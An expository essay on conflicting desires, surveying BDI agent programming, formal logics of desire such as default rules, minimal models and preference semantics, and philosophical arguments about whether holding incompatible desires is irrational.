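- One plan succeeds immediately if the robot already believes the floor is clean.
- Another ends the goal with success if the robot comes to believe this while it is working.
- A test at the end of each cleaning plan makes the plan fail if the robot does not believe the floor is clean, and a recovery plan then tries again.
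- A last plan ends the goal with failure if the robot learns that builders have torn up the floor.

The robot needs the recovery plan to try again, but it may then keep choosing the same unsuccessful plan. Hübner and colleagues therefore also offer a version that tries each plan only once, although the robot may then run out of plans and drop the goal with the floor still dirty. They also let an agent drop a goal when the reason for it disappears. For example, a robot on its way to fetch a beer can turn back if its owner no longer wants one.

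The language GOAL was designed to store descriptions of wanted states, called declarative goals. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues (2002) argued that a gap had opened between logics of agency and agent programming because programming frameworks lacked such goals. A GOAL agent stores both goals and beliefs, and its rules can refer to both. For example, a rule might allow a robot to sweep if it has the goal of a clean floor and does not believe the floor is clean. By default, the agent deletes a goal only when it believes it has achieved that goal, so the robot would keep the goal of a clean floor even after builders had torn the floor up.

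The GOAL language uses the word "goal" more loosely than Rao and Georgeff, who require an agent's goals to be compatible. Winikoff and colleagues explain that a GOAL agent may have both the goal that the floor be clean and the goal that it not be clean, because it could achieve them at different times. They also criticize the language for not allowing plans with a sequence of steps, which makes "fetch the broom, then sweep" awkward to write.

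Hübner and colleagues think their patterns make a special construct for declarative goals unnecessary, but Winikoff and colleagues think goals are important enough to represent directly. The patterns are enough for the four situations above. They are less convenient when a program has to compare its goals, because the information about each goal is spread across the conditions of several plans. The programmer has to foresee each clash between goals and write a condition to prevent it. The museum robot, for example, avoids patrolling on a low battery only because its programmer made "battery charged" a condition of the patrol plan.

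### What a program loses by storing only tasks

A program that stores only tasks cannot determine whether it has achieved a task's purpose, whether that purpose has become impossible, or whether two tasks have incompatible purposes. Programs that choose among conflicting goals, such as those written for the Jadex platform, need this information. Sardina and Padgham also point out that some standards of rational commitment are hard to state for a program that stores only tasks. Their agents never keep a goal they believe is achieved or has become impossible. They see no clear way to apply this requirement to purely procedural goals, because we don't know why the agent is carrying them out.

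Older systems also drop desires that someone else may satisfy, because a goal exists only while the agent is running plans for it and ends when no more plans are available. Braubach and Pokahr want agents to be able to keep "interest goals", even though the agents may be unable to do anything about them. Suppose a gardener waters the greenhouse and the robot has no hose. If the robot still has the goal that the greenhouse be watered, it has a reason not to shut off the water supply for another job. Similarly, an agent that wants a dry afternoon can at least avoid seeding the clouds, although Winikoff and colleagues say it makes no sense for an agent to have the goal of making the rain stop, since it cannot control the weather.

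Some goals are better stored as tasks. The museum robot patrols at night, and no state of "having patrolled" would let it stop early. Hübner and colleagues give it a patrol goal that it can never believe it has achieved, and have it drop the goal at dawn.

A program can also describe an action-desire declaratively. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues' notation expresses a goal to perform an action as the goal that the agent has performed it at some point. A robot could store "this robot has swept the floor" as a state to reach, so a declarative format does not guarantee that the robot will let a colleague help with the sweeping.

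### The BDI Ontology of 2025

In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations between them, which different programs can share. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) provides one for agents' mental states. It treats a desire, which is a mental state, as a different kind of thing from its content, which is a state of the world. Every desire must be linked to at least one state of the world by the relation "refers to".

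Zuppiroli and colleagues use "goal" differently, to mean a description of what a plan is meant to achieve rather than a mental state. Two agents can therefore share a goal without sharing a mental state. The ontology connects a desire to a goal only through an intention that fulfils the desire and a plan that the intention specifies. If an agent has a desire but has not formed an intention, the only formal record of what it wants is the state the desire refers to.

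That makes it important to choose the right state, but the ontology does little to ensure this. Beliefs and intentions also "refer to" states of the world, and the relation doesn't mark a state as wanted. In one of Zuppiroli and colleagues' tests, the language model GPT-4o used the ontology to describe an agent whose banking app reports that Ghadeh has requested $250. The model gave the agent a desire labelled "I desire to pay Ghadeh", but made both this desire and the agent's belief refer to the state in which the request has arrived. A program that checked for this state would treat the desire as satisfied before anyone had paid.

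Zuppiroli and colleagues offer their tests only as evidence that the approach is feasible, and the mistake is easy to correct. We could add a second state, in which Ghadeh has the money, and make the desire refer to it. The belief would still refer to the request, and the ontology's separate "motivates" relation would record that the belief prompted the desire.

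## When can desires not all be satisfied?

A set of desires is attainable if at least one course of events open to the agent satisfies all the desires in it, and jointly unattainable otherwise. The robot's four desires are jointly unattainable because satisfying them would take 13 hours and the robot has only 6.

A course of events includes what other people do. In the basic example nobody helps the robot, but if a nurse takes the parcel to the clinic, the robot has time to satisfy two of its other desires.

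"Open to the agent" can mean open given the facts or open given what the agent believes. An outside observer can use the facts, but the robot can rely only on its beliefs.

Removing a desire from an attainable set leaves an attainable set, because the same course of events still satisfies the rest. Adding a desire to an unattainable set therefore never makes it attainable. A single desire can also be unattainable by itself, such as the desire that pi be a rational number.

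### Where conflicts come from

Some desires contradict each other, such as the desire for a floor to be clean at noon and the desire for it not to be clean at noon. The time matters, since a floor can be clean in the morning and dirty by the evening.

Other desires are logically consistent but cannot all be satisfied under the laws of nature. Suppose a scientist wants a probe to orbit Mars and its pictures to reach Earth within a second of being taken. The scientist cannot have both, because a radio signal from Mars takes at least three minutes to reach Earth.

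The robot's desires conflict because its time is limited. Limited money can have the same effect. *Desires and Defaults* (Thomason 2010, the working version of a 2000 paper) describes someone who would like to take a long vacation and to save more this year but cannot afford both. An agent may discover such a conflict only while planning. Thomason also describes a traveller who decides what to see on a long-awaited trip, works out the cost and travelling time, and only then finds that the itinerary has to be shorter.

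Desires can also conflict because of the side effects of the available plans. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that plans the response to an earthquake. One of its actions is to build a shelter. The area must be evacuated during construction, and it stops being evacuated once the shelter is up. Suppose the program also wants the area to stay evacuated. An empty shelter in an evacuated area is possible, but the only action that produces a shelter also ends the evacuation. If the program could have a ready-made shelter dropped from a helicopter, the conflict might disappear. An agent therefore has to rule out every available plan to show that two desires are jointly unattainable.

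By contrast, a rule of conduct, at least in this program, can lower the net value of a goal without making it unattainable. The program has to stop distributing water for two units of time if it detects poison, but one of its goals is a working hospital, which needs water. It may break the rule for a penalty of 10, which is less than the hospital's value of 25.

Finally, an agent may see a conflict where there is none. Suppose watering the greenhouse takes two hours but the robot believes it takes three. The robot could deliver the parcel and water the greenhouse in six hours, but it will think it has to give one up. False beliefs can also hide conflicts. If watering instead takes four hours and the robot still believes it takes three, it may set out to water the greenhouse and deliver the sample, and run out of time.

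### Why checking pairs is not enough

The robot needs four hours for A (the parcel) and three each for B (the sample), C (the greenhouse) and D (the floor).

| Desires | Hours needed | Attainable in 6 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| A and one other | 7 | No |
| Any two of B, C and D | 6 | Yes |
| B, C and D | 9 | No |
| A and two others | 10 | No |
| All four | 13 | No |

The minimal conflicts are {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, D} and {B, C, D}. Each is unattainable but becomes attainable if the robot gives up any one of its members. The set {A, B, C} is also unattainable, but it isn't minimal, since giving up C leaves {A, B}, which is still unattainable. The maximal compatible sets are {A}, {B, C}, {B, D} and {C, D}. The robot can satisfy all the desires in any one of these sets, but not if it adds another desire.

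A program that compared desires only two at a time would find the three conflicts that involve A but miss {B, C, D}. After dropping A, it would find no further conflict and begin nine hours of work. With seven hours available, it would find no conflicts, because every pair of desires would fit, even though no three would. A minimal conflict can contain any number of desires. For example, seven one-hour jobs do not fit into six hours, but any six of them do.

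*A logical model of Theory of Mind for virtual agents* (Belkaid and Sabouret, 2014) uses a test that can miss conflicts among three or more desires. Its agent, which takes part in simulated job interviews, can adopt a new desire because satisfying it would help satisfy an existing one. Before doing so, the agent checks whether it strongly believes that satisfying the new desire would rule out something it already wants. The test compares the new desire with only one existing desire at a time. Suppose D is compatible with B and with C, but not with both together. An agent that wanted B and C could still adopt D, unless it also had a separate desire for the combined state "B and C".

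Testing every combination takes longer. Four desires form 15 non-empty sets, and twenty form more than a million. A program can skip many of these, since any set that contains a known conflict is unattainable and any subset of an attainable set is attainable. It can also find the maximal compatible sets from the minimal conflicts by giving up at least one desire from each conflict and no more than necessary. If the robot gives up A, it resolves the three conflicting pairs and needs to give up only one of B, C and D to resolve the conflict among them. If it keeps A, it has to give up B, C and D.

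Shams and colleagues' program generates plans and accepts any plan that satisfies at least one goal as a solution. If one plan satisfies several goals, the program can achieve them together, so it does not need to compare goals in advance.

### Rao and Georgeff's goal worlds

A logic of desire should tell us what follows from an agent's wanting certain things. The best-known logic for BDI agents does this only for goals, which cannot conflict. In Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic, an agent has a statement as a goal if the statement is true in all of its goal worlds, the trees of futures it is aiming for. Three rules hold for goals:

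- The agent has every logical truth as a goal.
- If it has as goals both p and "if p, then q", it also has q as a goal.
- It never has both p and not-p as goals.

The last rule holds because there is always at least one goal world, and p and not-p cannot both be true in it.

A further condition links goals to beliefs. For every world the agent considers possible, there must be a goal world whose branches all come from it. Suppose every goal world has a branch on which the parcel reaches the clinic. Each world the agent considers possible then has such a branch too, so the agent believes that the parcel can reach the clinic, though not necessarily that it will.

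The condition doesn't hold in reverse, because an agent may also have goal worlds that are not part of any world it considers possible. Rao and Georgeff's dental patient therefore need not have pain as a goal, because the filling is painless in one of these extra goal worlds.

The robot believes that no branch leads to both A and B, so it cannot have both the goal that A comes about on every branch it aims for and the goal that B does. But it can have the weaker goals that A remain possible and that B remain possible, because one tree can have a branch for each. These weaker goals would describe a robot that has not yet chosen between the parcel and the sample and wants to keep both options open.

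The condition is strict when the agent is uncertain. Suppose the robot thinks delivering the parcel may take three hours or four. A and B both fit into six hours if the delivery takes three, but not if it takes four. Since the robot needs a goal world cut from each possibility, it cannot have both A and B as goals. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, in *Belief-Goal Relationships in Possibilistic Goal Generation*, are more permissive. They treat a set of desires as consistent if the agent assigns a possibility above zero to some world that satisfies all of them, so their agent could aim for both A and B. Belkaid and Sabouret take a middle position, in which the agent rejects a new desire only if its belief in the clash exceeds a set threshold.

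In *Intentions*, a chapter on the logic of agents, Singh objects that Rao and Georgeff identify goals with desires and then make them consistent, although desires often conflict. The objection is only partly fair to their 1991 paper, which describes goals as desires that the agent has chosen. But the paper's logic represents only the chosen desires, not the conflicting ones the agent chose from. Singh thought a logic of those conflicting desires would be of little use for designing agents because, he argued, it is hard to state any rational rule for acting on desires that contradict each other or the agent's beliefs.

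### From two wants to a contradiction

It might seem that Rao and Georgeff could allow conflicting desires by dropping the rule against having both p and not-p. However, their other two rules imply agglomeration, the inference from wanting p and wanting q to wanting both p and q:

1. "If p, then if q, then both p and q" is a logical truth, so the agent wants it.
2. The agent wants p, so it wants "if q, then both p and q".
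3. The agent wants q, so it wants both p and q.

Agglomeration makes sense for goals, since an agent is supposed to be able to pursue them together, but with desires it can produce one that cannot be satisfied. Suppose Nora wants the floor to be clean at noon, because an inspector is coming and she is proud of the station. She also wants it not to be clean then, so that the inspector sees how badly the station needs more staff. By agglomeration, she wants the floor to be both clean and not clean at noon.

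If we add a rule that nobody wants a contradiction, Nora cannot have the two desires we started with. Without the rule, she wants everything, including for the laboratory to burn down, because a contradiction implies every statement and an agent in this logic wants whatever follows from what it wants. Thinking in terms of worlds gives the same result. No world contains a floor that is both clean and not clean, so Nora has no wanted worlds, and any statement is trivially true in every member of an empty set.

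The robot's desires for A and B are less troublesome. By agglomeration, it wants both A and B, which is not a contradiction. It seems natural to say that the robot wants both jobs done even though it believes this is impossible. A contradiction would require another rule connecting desires with beliefs. For example, suppose an agent wanted everything it believed would follow from getting what it wanted. The robot believes that A rules out B, so it would want not-B as well as B, and would have the same problem as Nora. Rao and Georgeff reject this rule, which would make the dental patient want pain.

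We can therefore test a logic of desire on both cases. It should be able to represent Nora's desires that the floor be clean and that it not be clean, and the robot's desires for A and B, without implying that either agent wants everything. Whether Nora is at fault for having such desires is a separate question.

### Giving up agglomeration

The most direct solution is to drop the inference. Rao and Georgeff mention a type of logic that does this, Brian Chellas's minimal models, but for a different problem. In Rao and Georgeff's own logic, agents unrealistically believe every logical truth and have it as a goal, and minimal models would partly correct this.

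In a minimal model, an agent has a list of sets of possible worlds rather than a single set of wanted worlds. It wants p if the set of all worlds where p is true is on the list. Nora's list includes the set of worlds where the floor is clean at noon and, separately, the set of worlds where it is not. The list need not include the empty set, so she can have both desires without wanting a contradiction.

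The robot's list has an entry for each of its four desires. To find out whether A and B conflict, the robot looks for worlds that belong to both entries and checks whether it believes any of them are possible. This approach can therefore represent both Nora's desires and the robot's, although checking attainability is an extra step.

The cost is that some harmless inferences are lost as well. The robot wants B and wants C, and has time for both, but we can no longer infer that it wants both B and C. We might try to allow agglomeration only when the two desired states can occur together. This fails if agents also want whatever follows from what they want:

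1. Nora wants the floor to be clean at noon.
2. So she wants it to be true that the floor is clean at noon or the laboratory burns down.
3. She also wants the floor not to be clean at noon.
4. The states in steps 2 and 3 can occur together, so she wants both.
5. If both occur, the laboratory burns down, so she wants that too.

The problem comes from combining Nora's desire for a floor that isn't clean with a statement derived from her desire for a clean one. We can avoid it by grouping her original desires into maximal compatible sets and drawing conclusions only within each set. In Nora's case, each set contains one desire. Thomason's default rules have much the same effect.

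### Desires as default rules

A default rule allows an agent to draw a conclusion unless something else it accepts rules that conclusion out. Thomason takes this idea from Raymond Reiter's default logic and first applies it to beliefs. In one example, a man has a reason to believe his porch light is off, because he asked his daughter to turn it off. He also has a reason to believe it is on, because it was on when he last saw it. His daughter is reliable, so he concludes it is off.

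Thomason thinks desires work similarly. An agent starts with many "wishes" (desires, in the terms used here), and those that survive become its "wants" (goals). He represents each wish as a default rule. An extension is, roughly, a set of conclusions an agent reaches by applying every rule it can without contradicting itself. When rules conflict, there can be several extensions.

Nora has one rule in favour of a clean floor and another in favour of a floor that is not clean. Applying either rule blocks the other, so she has two extensions. Neither contains a contradiction, so it does not follow that she wants the laboratory to burn down. She keeps both rules whichever extension she chooses, so the program still has a record of both desires.

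The robot has four rules and a firm belief about which jobs fit into six hours. If it starts with A, its beliefs block the other three rules. If it starts with B, it can add C or D, but not both. Its extensions therefore match its maximal compatible sets, {A}, {B, C}, {B, D} and {C, D}. The three-way conflict among B, C and D needs no special treatment, because each new conclusion must be consistent with everything already in the extension.

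Using the same kind of rule for beliefs and desires creates a risk of wishful thinking. For example, a hiker believes it will rain and that rain will make her wet, but she would like to stay dry. If her desire could override her belief, she might conclude that she will stay dry. Thomason therefore gives beliefs priority over desires, but wishful thinking is still possible in another of his examples. Someone wants decaffeinated coffee and knows he can have it only if the café has some. He has no other belief about whether it does, so nothing stops him from concluding that it must.

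To prevent this, Thomason adds plans. In the extended logic, a desired state can be part of an extension only if it follows from the agent's beliefs and the steps of its plan. The agent therefore can't conclude that the café has the coffee just because it wants it. Thomason illustrates conflicting desires with three blocks on a table. The agent wants block *a* to be on block *c* eventually, and wants the same for block *b*. "Eventually" here means at the end of the plan, and *c* has room for only one block. One extension therefore contains a plan to move *a* and another a plan to move *b*, but none satisfies both desires. Putting *a* on *c*, taking it off and then putting *b* there would satisfy only the desire about *b*.

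Thomason thinks the logic should only make the alternative extensions clear, and that choosing between them should involve comparing their utilities. He also acknowledges that his simple language cannot express many ordinary desires, such as wanting to be home before guests arrive.

*The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2015) also uses rules, but its rules list alternatives in order of preference. For example, on Saturdays Alice would most like to visit John, then to visit her parents, then to watch a film at home. Under another rule, if John is sick, she would rather not visit him, but if she does, the visit should be short. If John is sick on a Saturday, Alice desires both to visit him and not to visit him. If she cannot decide which rule matters more, neither gives her a goal. If she decides the Saturday rule matters more, her goals are to visit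 John and to keep the visit short.

This logic can represent Nora's desires as long as she has not ranked her reasons. Once Alice ranks the Saturday rule higher, though, Governatori and colleagues no longer count her as wanting not to visit John, and they say it would be irrational to conclude that she still does. Thomason's approach seems more accurate here. After people decide which of two things matters more, they often still want the other, and a program that has deleted a desire cannot return to it when circumstances change.

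### Desires as preferences

A third approach derives desires from the agent's preferences, its ranking of possible worlds. On one definition, the robot wants B if it ranks every world with B at least as high as every world without it. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, prove that this definition is too crude for an agent with several desires. Suppose the robot wants both B and C in this sense. It must rank a world with only B at least as high as a world with only C, because only the first has B. The reverse must also hold, because only the second has C. So the robot must be indifferent between the two worlds, although we said that B is worth 5 and C is worth 4. With this definition, an agent can distinguish complete success, partial success and complete failure, but it can't rank one partial success above another.

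Doyle and colleagues instead define a desire as a preference for a state over its opposite, other things being equal. To find out whether the robot wants B, we compare worlds that differ only in whether B holds. The robot can then want both B and C and still prefer B alone to C alone.

Nora does not fit this definition. If she strictly prefers a clean floor to one that is not clean, other things being equal, she cannot also have the opposite preference. She could be indifferent, but then she would not be pulled in both directions.

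Preferences can depend on circumstances, however. In Doyle and colleagues' example, an agent prefers to wear a raincoat when standing in the rain and prefers not to wear one otherwise. Wearing a raincoat is a desire given that the agent is in the rain, but neither wearing one nor going without one is a desire in general. Nora might prefer a clean floor if the inspector is checking hygiene and a dirty one if the inspector is checking staffing. These conditional preferences do not settle which floor she prefers if she expects the inspector to check both.

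The robot's desires for A and B are compatible. It prefers the parcel to be at the clinic whether or not the sample is in the laboratory, and it prefers the sample to be in the laboratory wherever the parcel is. Doyle and colleagues prove that an agent with two simple desires about separate facts also wants the combination, so the robot wants both A and B. This limited form of agglomeration doesn't apply to Nora's desires, because "clean" and "not clean" concern the same fact.

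The comparison includes worlds where A and B both come about, which the robot believes to be impossible. Doyle and colleagues also give a version that excludes worlds the agent has ruled out. In that version, the robot still wants A and still wants B, because it prefers having either one alone to having neither. It no longer has a strict desire for both together, because no world with both is left to rank.

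This version does not work for every conflict. Suppose a scientist wants Ann to be the next director and also wants Bo to be, and she knows exactly one of them will get the job. If Ann does not get it, Bo does, so no two worlds she considers possible differ only in whether Ann gets it. With no such worlds to compare, she has no strict desire for either appointment under this version. To represent her desires, we have to include worlds she believes are impossible, such as one in which Ann and Bo share the job.

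An agent can want a combination without wanting its parts. Someone may prefer a pair of gloves to no gloves, but no gloves to a single glove. She then wants both gloves together but neither glove alone. Doyle and colleagues point out that many planning programs split a goal into parts and pursue each part as a goal, which may give the agent goals that it does not want. *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, a companion paper by Wellman and Doyle, concludes that defining goals by preferences preserves some of the common operations of planning programs, but not all. Such preferences also complicate the treatment of conflict, because if the person can get only one glove, it is not worth pursuing.

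### Degrees of desire

Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi assign two numbers between 0 and 1 to each world, one for how possible the agent thinks it is and one for how desirable it is. An agent desires a state only as much as the least desirable world in which that state holds. In their example, Dr Gent has had a conference paper accepted and may have to travel to Lisbon to present it. He desires a plane ticket and a hotel room together to degree 0.75, but each considered separately to degree 0, because in some worlds he has one without the other, and those worlds have desirability 0.

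The robot can desire both A and B to a degree above zero, because the desirability of a world does not depend on whether that world is possible. But every world that satisfies both desires has possibility 0, so the two are inconsistent given the robot's beliefs. The same test finds the conflict between B, C and D, because it checks whether any world with possibility above 0 satisfies the whole set.

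Nora's desires are harder to represent. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi intend their model to allow inconsistent desires. Suppose Nora desires a clean floor to degree 0.6 and a floor that is not clean to degree 0.4. By their definition, every world with a clean floor has a desirability of at least 0.6, and every other world has at least 0.4. Every world therefore has at least 0.4, including those in which the laboratory burns down, so Nora desires the fire to degree 0.4 or more. The model avoids a contradiction, but it implies that she desires everything to some degree.

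Belkaid and Sabouret avoid this result by excluding desires like Nora's. In their model, an agent with an attitude of 0.6 towards a clean floor has an attitude of −0.6 towards a floor that is not clean. The agent can still have desires that are incompatible only because of its other beliefs, such as the robot's desires for A and B.

A designer who wants to represent people like Nora would therefore do better with default rules or minimal models, which store each desire separately. Preferences or degrees are enough for a robot whose conflicts all come from limited time, and unlike Thomason's rules, they also record how much the robot wants each state.

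## Is it irrational to want things that cannot all be had?

Bratman describes wanting to play basketball today and wanting to finish a paper today, while knowing that he cannot do both. He sees nothing irrational in this, though it would be irrational to intend both, because intentions have to fit together into a plan. If he believed that he would play and also believed that he would finish the paper, he would be making a mistake:

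1. To believe something is to take it to be true, so a false belief is mistaken.
2. If two beliefs cannot both be true, at least one of them is false.
3. So a person with two such beliefs is mistaken about something.

A mistake is not always irrational, because good evidence can mislead us. But someone who knows that two of their beliefs cannot both be true knows that one is false, and it is irrational to go on holding both. The corresponding argument about desires would be:

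1. An unsatisfied desire is mistaken.
2. If two desires cannot both be satisfied, at least one will go unsatisfied.
3. So a person with two such desires is mistaken about something.

The first premise is false for desires, because they have a different direction of fit from beliefs. If Bratman stays in and works, he only misses a game.

Having conflicting desires could still be a mistake for another reason. Perhaps we should want only what is good, and two conflicting desires cannot both be for good things. Or perhaps rationality requires our desires to be compatible, even if each is fine on its own.

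### What happens to the losing side

In "Ethical Consistency", an essay in *Problems of the Self*, Bernard Williams compares conflicts of belief, desire and obligation. In his example of conflicting beliefs, a man believes that a certain person became a minister in October 1964 and also believes that this person is a Conservative. The two beliefs are logically consistent, but no one who became a minister then was a Conservative. Once the man learns this, at least one of his beliefs will tend to weaken.

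Desires, by contrast, need not weaken when a person discovers that they conflict. A thirsty, lazy man is sitting comfortably, and his drinks are elsewhere. He wants a drink and wants to stay in his chair, and discovering that he can't have both weakens neither desire. Williams thinks that describing him as wanting to sit and wanting to get up hides the source of the problem, because he has no interest in getting up for its own sake. If somebody brought him a drink, he would have everything he wanted.

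Deciding that a belief is false means giving it up, except in odd cases where people say they can't help believing something. But a desire can remain after an agent decides not to act on it. If Bratman finishes his paper instead of playing today, he may want to play tomorrow, and if today's game was the last of the season, he may regret missing it.

People can also regret losing a belief. A father, for example, may finally have to accept that his son did not survive a shipwreck. To explain his regret, we have to mention both that he believed his son was alive and that he wanted him to be. By contrast, wanting to play a game is enough to explain regret at missing it.

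Williams thinks obligations resemble desires in this respect. Suppose a man breaks a promise because something more important comes up, and he is sure he acted for the best. If conflicts of obligation were like conflicts of belief, he would have discovered that he never had to keep the promise, and he ought to feel relieved to have avoided an error. Instead he may feel regret and try to make it up to the person he let down. Williams regards this as a reassuring sign that the man takes promises seriously. In a more extreme case, Agamemnon kills his daughter so that a military expedition can go ahead. Even if he believes he did the better thing, it would be glib to call him irrational for lying awake over it.

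Obligations also differ from desires because we aren't free to ignore them, so we can't avoid a conflict between obligations by losing interest in them. Someone tired of conflicting desires can try to want less, and Williams thinks a rational person will sometimes discourage a desire that leads to frustration. Taken too far, this policy leaves a person with hardly any life, but it isn't inconsistent.

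Regret shows that a desire is not necessarily mistaken just because a person decides against it, but this does not make it rational to have had both desires, since an addict's craving may also outlast a decision to give up a drug. Verdejo (2020) makes a similar objection in *Norms for pure desire*, suggesting that Williams has described what it is like to have conflicting desires, or how people fall short of full rationality, without showing that the desires are permissible.

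### Does it matter why the desires conflict?

Bratman could satisfy both of his desires if the day were longer. Nora wants the floor to be clean at noon and also wants it not to be clean at noon, so no change in the facts would satisfy both desires. One could therefore criticize Nora for her desires without criticizing Bratman for his.

Marino (2009), in *On essentially conflicting desires*, argues that it would be a mistake to call people irrational for wanting things that cannot all be had. She first claims that desires are inconsistent if they could not all be fulfilled, whatever their logical form. Someone who wants a table to be round and also wants it to be square has inconsistent desires, though neither contains the word "not". Marino calls a conflict essential if no possible world satisfies both desires. She also claims that essential conflicts are common and no worse for an agent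 than contingent ones, such as Bratman's.

Verdejo reports one of her examples, adapted from Patricia Greenspan, in which my friend and I are both being considered for a prize. I want her to win because I am happy when people I care about succeed, but I also want her not to win because I would like the prize myself.

Marino's second claim is plausible because in either kind of conflict, the agent can satisfy at most one of the two desires and has to choose between them. Bratman could have done both things on a longer day, but that is little comfort to him. If he is not at fault for wanting both, it is hard to see why I would be at fault for wanting my friend to win and also wanting her not to.

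The kinds of conflict can also be hard to tell apart. Williams imagines an Australian who wants to spend Christmas both in wintry Austria and at home in the heat. It isn't clear whether any change in the facts would allow both. If only essential conflicts were irrational, the Australian would have to settle a question about space and time to know whether he was being irrational.

The two conflicts still differ in practice, because the robot could find a colleague to help with the parcel or the sample, but nobody could help Nora satisfy both of her desires. Williams points out, though, that conflicts like hers can often be resolved just as well by removing a desire. When we want to avoid something only because of a bad feature, removing that feature removes the desire, and we lose nothing. For example, if the committee awarded two prizes, I would no longer mind my friend's winning.

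I might therefore deny that my desires were ever inconsistent. Perhaps I wanted my friend to succeed and wanted a prize for myself, and these desires conflicted only because there was one prize.

### Jackson's glass of wine

Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, discuss a theory of this kind that Frank Jackson proposed in 1985. Jackson is attracted by the thought of wine with dinner. He then realizes that if he drinks it he won't be able to mark some logic exercises afterwards, so he decides to go without. He seems to want the wine and to want to mark the exercises. Jackson explains the case by ranking three possible evenings:

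| Rank | Evening |
|---|---|
| 1 | He marks the exercises and has no wine |
| 2 | He has the wine and does not mark the exercises |
| 3 | The same as the second evening, but without the wine |

His desire to mark the exercises is a preference for the first evening over the second, and his apparent desire for wine is a preference for the second over the third. A single consistent ranking can contain both preferences, so Jackson concludes that they do not really conflict.

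Jackson calls this the feature theory. On this theory, the person wants the evening of marking to come about. He doesn't want the evening of drinking to come about, but he wants it to have a certain feature, wine. Jackson therefore thinks he doesn't really want to drink the wine.

The theory also fits Portia, who would like a Porsche that would ruin her financially. She would rather keep her money than buy the car, but would rather be ruined with a Porsche than without one. Bratman might rank finishing the paper first, playing basketball second and doing neither last.

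We could accept the ranking and still say that Jackson wants the wine. On Doyle and colleagues' definition, to desire something is to prefer it to its opposite, other things being equal. The second and third evenings differ only in the wine, so preferring the second is a desire for wine. This description seems better, because Jackson would presumably open the bottle if he found that a colleague had already marked the exercises. On this view, he really has both desires, and the ranking shows why having both is harmless.

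Feldman and Hazlett object that the theory cannot cover every conflict, because it requires the person to prefer one option and people sometimes don't. In their main example, someone wants to have a child and also wants not to. She would like to care for somebody from the beginning of their life, and she is curious what her child would be like. She would also like to sleep through the night and take vacations on a whim, and she worries that the child might be miserable. She prefers neither option. The same could be true of Jackson and the wine if he had not made up his mind.

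A defender of Jackson might say that such a person is indifferent and ranks the two options equally. But if she were, any small advantage would settle the matter. Suppose she learns that the government will pay parents slightly more than she thought. An indifferent person would now prefer to have a child, whereas this one would probably be as undecided as before. Feldman and Hazlett note that her attitudes violate completeness, the assumption in decision theory that an agent can rank any two options, at least as equals. (Some philosophers also deny that desires reduce to preferences at all.)

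### A rule against inconsistent desires

Verdejo accepts that people can have inconsistent desires but thinks they are less than fully rational when they do. His example is Theresa, who wants Britain to leave the European Union and also wants it to remain. She gives convincing reasons for each desire, and her friends stop taking her seriously on the subject.

He proposes a rule called Consistent Desire, which forbids wanting p while wanting not-p. The rule leaves open which desire to give up, and it applies only to desires held at the same time, so Theresa may change her mind. Someone who breaks it may still be rational on the whole. Verdejo adds a rule that a person should want p and q together if and only if they want p and want q, which includes agglomeration.

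Bratman's desires to play basketball and to finish a paper do not break the rule against inconsistency, because playing basketball does not in itself rule out finishing a paper. The desires conflict only because of what he knows about the day. People may also passionately want what they know to be impossible, such as for someone they love to live forever. Verdejo's criticism therefore applies only to essential conflicts like Theresa's and Nora's.

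Verdejo bases his argument for the rule on what it takes to understand a desire. Suppose someone says she wants the wall to be green but denies wanting it to have any colour. We would doubt that she understood what she was saying or really had the desire. So a rational person's desires have to respect some logical relations between their contents. Verdejo concludes that coherence is, on the face of it, a mark of rationality in desires, as it is in beliefs.

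The step from respecting some relations to avoiding inconsistency needs more support. Verdejo himself points out that different attitudes have different rules. Rationality requires someone who doubts whether it will rain to doubt also whether it will stay dry, but it forbids believing both that it will rain and that it will stay dry. The green wall example does not show which of these patterns desire follows, if either.

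Verdejo also answers several alleged counterexamples. In one, Casanova wants a kiss but also wants the woman to refuse him, so that he will enjoy the chase more. Verdejo seems right to reply that Casanova wants her to refuse now and kiss him later, which is consistent.

He is less convincing about Sinhababu's case, in which you want to stay single but also want to marry George Clooney. Verdejo imagines that Clooney proposes and asks whether you want to marry him. You could say you don't know, but he would not accept "I do and I don't." Verdejo also says my friend would be puzzled to hear that I both want her to win the prize and want her not to.

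But people do give answers like "part of me wants to", and these are often more informative than "I don't know". Clooney learns from such an answer that you are not simply waiting for more information about him. He may still be dissatisfied, because he asked for a decision as well as a report of your desires. Verdejo adds that you would be disagreeing with yourself about whether the marriage is desirable. This follows only if desiring something involves seeing it as desirable overall, not just in some way.

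Marino thinks that any commitment to coherence is pragmatic, varies between agents and can give way to other considerations. Verdejo replies that this begs the question against the view that coherence is a mark of rationality. Ventham and Coninx similarly object, in *The Benefits of Ambivalence and the Context of Suicide Intervention*, that defining rationality as the avoidance of contradictory desires risks assuming what we set out to prove. They suggest asking instead whether a person's desires respond to good reasons.

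The rule can also have unwelcome consequences. *A Puzzle About Desire* shows that, together with some other plausible principles, it implies that an ideally rational agent never wants the world to be different from how she thinks it is. For example, she could not believe that the floor is dirty and want it to be clean. An agent without such desires would have no reason to clean anything, so anyone who keeps the rule has to give up one of the other principles.

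The rule may sometimes be too lenient. Coren (2024), in *Consistent desires and climate change*, considers people who want to make the sacrifices needed to stop polluting at some point but want not to make them this year. Coren argues that these two desires are inconsistent. On any one occasion, both seem satisfiable, because people could stop next year. But if they want the same thing every year, "this year" refers to a new year each time, and they never stop. An agent could miss this conflict if its rule compares only the desires held at one time. The robot would have the same problem if it always wanted to clean the floor today, but not in the next hour.

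### Good in one way and bad in another

In 1980, Greenspan defended conflicting emotions by contrasting them with judgments. Feldman and Hazlett explain that, on her view, a judgment has to take account of all the relevant evidence. If I have evidence that my friend will win the prize and evidence that she won't, I can weigh the two together and reach one conclusion about how likely she is to win. Greenspan thinks that emotions can't be combined like this. An emotion is appropriate if there are adequate reasons for it, even if there are also reasons against it. So it may be appropriate for me both to want my friend to win and to want her not to, and I don't need to try to resolve the conflict.

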